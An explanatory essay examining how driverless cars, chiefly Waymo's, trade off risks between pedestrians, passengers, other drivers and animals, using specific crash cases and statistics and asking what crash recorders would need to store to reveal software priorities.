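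NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The car's caution is a better question than which way it should have steered, because the most important decision came before the girl appeared. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records contain one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child.

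The car may also have had a choice between harms. The girl was crossing from its left and had almost passed its front right corner, so steering left might have missed her but scraped the waiting cars. The rule "people before property" would favor steering left if that were safer for everyone, including the people in those cars. Neither Waymo's statement nor the NTSB's account mentions whether the software evaluated steering.

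### Braking for a cat

Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that in May 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked suddenly for a cat crossing the street but still hit it, and the cat ran away. Several cars then ran into the Waymo and into each other. An airbag went off, but no person was hurt. That December, a dog ran into the path of another Waymo in Phoenix. The car braked and changed lanes to the right, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The articles give no speeds for either crash.

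A strict rule of people before animals would forbid braking hard for a cat if this put the people behind in more danger. These crashes are only weak evidence that Waymo's software doesn't follow such a rule. The software may have underestimated the danger from behind, or left it out of the calculation because following drivers are responsible for keeping their distance. It may also not have identified the cat with certainty. If there were a 1% chance that the shape was a toddler whom the car would otherwise injure, even a strict people-first rule would favor braking whenever the added risk of injuring someone behind was below 1%.

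Waymo reports about 180 crashes with injuries over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 88 of them were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Compared with Waymo's estimate for human drivers over the same distance, front-to-rear injury crashes were 48% lower, while crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% lower, at 7 instead of an estimated 93. People in the vehicles behind also seem to be safer overall. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. Braking hard to protect a pedestrian may still cause some individual crashes from behind.

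### Swerving around riders

In a video described by MotorBiscuit, an electric scooter rider in Austin fell into the street and a Waymo swerved around them, probably preventing a serious injury. The video cannot show whether the car had first checked that the next lane was clear, or whether it would have hit another vehicle to avoid the rider.

A slower case in San Francisco involved more of a trade-off. A Waymo came up behind a group of people on scooters and other small vehicles and moved into the oncoming lane. Government Technology reported that it passed several cyclists and four oncoming vehicles, which were in the lane farthest from it. A unicyclist got in front of it, apparently to guide it back. It spent 30 seconds on the wrong side, according to heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*.

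Waymo said the car had detected a risk that someone in the group had fallen, began to pass when the oncoming lane was clear, and then stayed in it to avoid cutting the riders off. The car therefore reduced the danger to the riders by creating a risk of a head-on collision. Ranking people above property would not have helped, since both dangers were to people. The car could also have waited behind the group and lost only time. Half a minute is long enough for a car to revise its plan, unlike the half second in a typical trolley case.

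Human drivers also make poor trade-offs between possible collisions. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver who reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision, but contributed to a different one that injured a member of the public.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing to drive, even though it seems like a natural default. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

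Moving after a crash can do more harm than staying still. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, which is sensible after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A rule never to move after hitting someone would have prevented this, but would fail in other cases. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo traveling at 35 miles an hour and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 miles an hour, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests Waymo may have made its software more cautious about moving after studying the Cruise crash.

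These two crashes support the particularist's worry about fixed rules, since staying put would have been right in San Francisco and was wrong in Scottsdale. But a sensor that detected a person under the car, and a written rule for what to do then, would have helped in both crashes, so the remedy need not be learned judgment.

### How ordinary driving divides risk

Most trade-offs never appear in a crash report. A vehicle that moves away from a cyclist gets closer to oncoming traffic. A longer following distance protects the people in the car ahead but slows everyone behind, and driving faster saves passengers time but puts pedestrians at some risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) suggests that journalists use the trolley problem as a stand-in for these subtler decisions, which have uncertain and often minor consequences. The trolley problem is easy to criticize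 for its two fixed options and certain outcomes, but vehicles must still make the subtler decisions.

Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or more than half a million a day. If each car made only ten choices about its speed or position per mile, the fleet would make more than 5 million a day.

Suppose a fleet passes 200,000 cyclists a day on two-way streets (all figures here are invented). In the middle of the lane, each pass has a 4 in 100 million chance of injuring the cyclist and a 1 in 100 million chance of injuring someone in an oncoming car. If the vehicle moves slightly away from the cyclist, both chances are 2 in 100 million. Over a year, the move lowers the expected number of injured cyclists from 2.9 to 1.5 and raises the expected number of people injured in oncoming cars from 0.7 to 1.5. Total injuries fall, but about 0.7 a year now happen to people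 who would otherwise have been safe. No single pass looks like a dilemma, and "people before property" doesn't help choose between the positions because every injury is to a person.

Waymo's cars seem to have made several groups safer. The company reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcycles than its human benchmark. This partly meets the German commission's condition that a rule should reduce everyone's risk "in equal measure", although the reductions were not equal. The figures don't measure whether the cars divide the remaining risk fairly. A fleet could, for its passengers' convenience, pass cyclists a little too closely and still injure far fewer of them than human drivers do.

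Waymo's data come from taxis on city streets, so they do not measure how often other robots face similar choices. An industrial arm can usually stop without being hit from behind, but a humanoid that stops while carrying something heavy may drop it on someone. Sidewalk delivery robots move slowly, but they operate among people who cannot always get out of the way.

### Whether a written order governs current vehicles

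Older statements suggest that Google once used simple orders. LexBlog describes a Google car that first avoided pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and finally fixed objects. This order ranks things to avoid hitting rather than injuries, but it puts the most vulnerable people first. According to Ethics Alarms, Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google X, said in 2014 that a car that could not escape would "go for the smaller thing". Taken literally, his rule conflicts with the first, because a pedestrian is smaller than a parked van. Both accounts are secondhand and do not establish what any car does today.

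Waymo has described what its cars detected and did in the Santa Monica collision and the San Francisco detour, but has not mentioned a ranking of harms in those explanations. Tesla has been more explicit about its method. Its vice president Ashok Elluswamy says that a network trained on human driving handles trade-offs between harms. That rules out a written order for the choices he describes, but outsiders still don't know what priorities the network has learned.

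### What crash records leave out

Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA. A typical narrative, in Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a passenger in San Francisco who opened a door into the path of a scooter. It gives the time, the direction of travel and the car's position, and it states that the passenger was not wearing a seat belt and that the software was in control. Street names are blacked out. Understanding AI reports that Tesla redacts almost everything important, including the whole narrative.

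Even a complete narrative describes movements and impacts, which rarely reveal the software's priorities. The Santa Monica car might have braked because its software ranks people first, because braking came out best in a weighted sum, or because a learned model was trained on thousands of examples of drivers braking. To tell which, investigators would need to know what other maneuvers were possible and how dangerous the software estimated each one to be. Even the European rules do not require recorders to store this information.

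The insurer Allianz has used claims from German motorways to examine what recorders should store for an impartial accident investigation. Finding out what the software prioritized protecting takes more data than finding out who caused the crash. The recorder would have to store the objects the car detected, with their probabilities, and the paths it considered, with the estimated risk to each person and the score used to choose between paths.

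A learned model may produce a single path and have no rejected alternatives to record. The company would then need to preserve the sensor data and the exact software version so that investigators could rerun the scene with one thing changed. For the Phoenix crash, they could remove the cars behind the Waymo, or replace the cat with a cardboard box, and see whether the Waymo still braked as hard.
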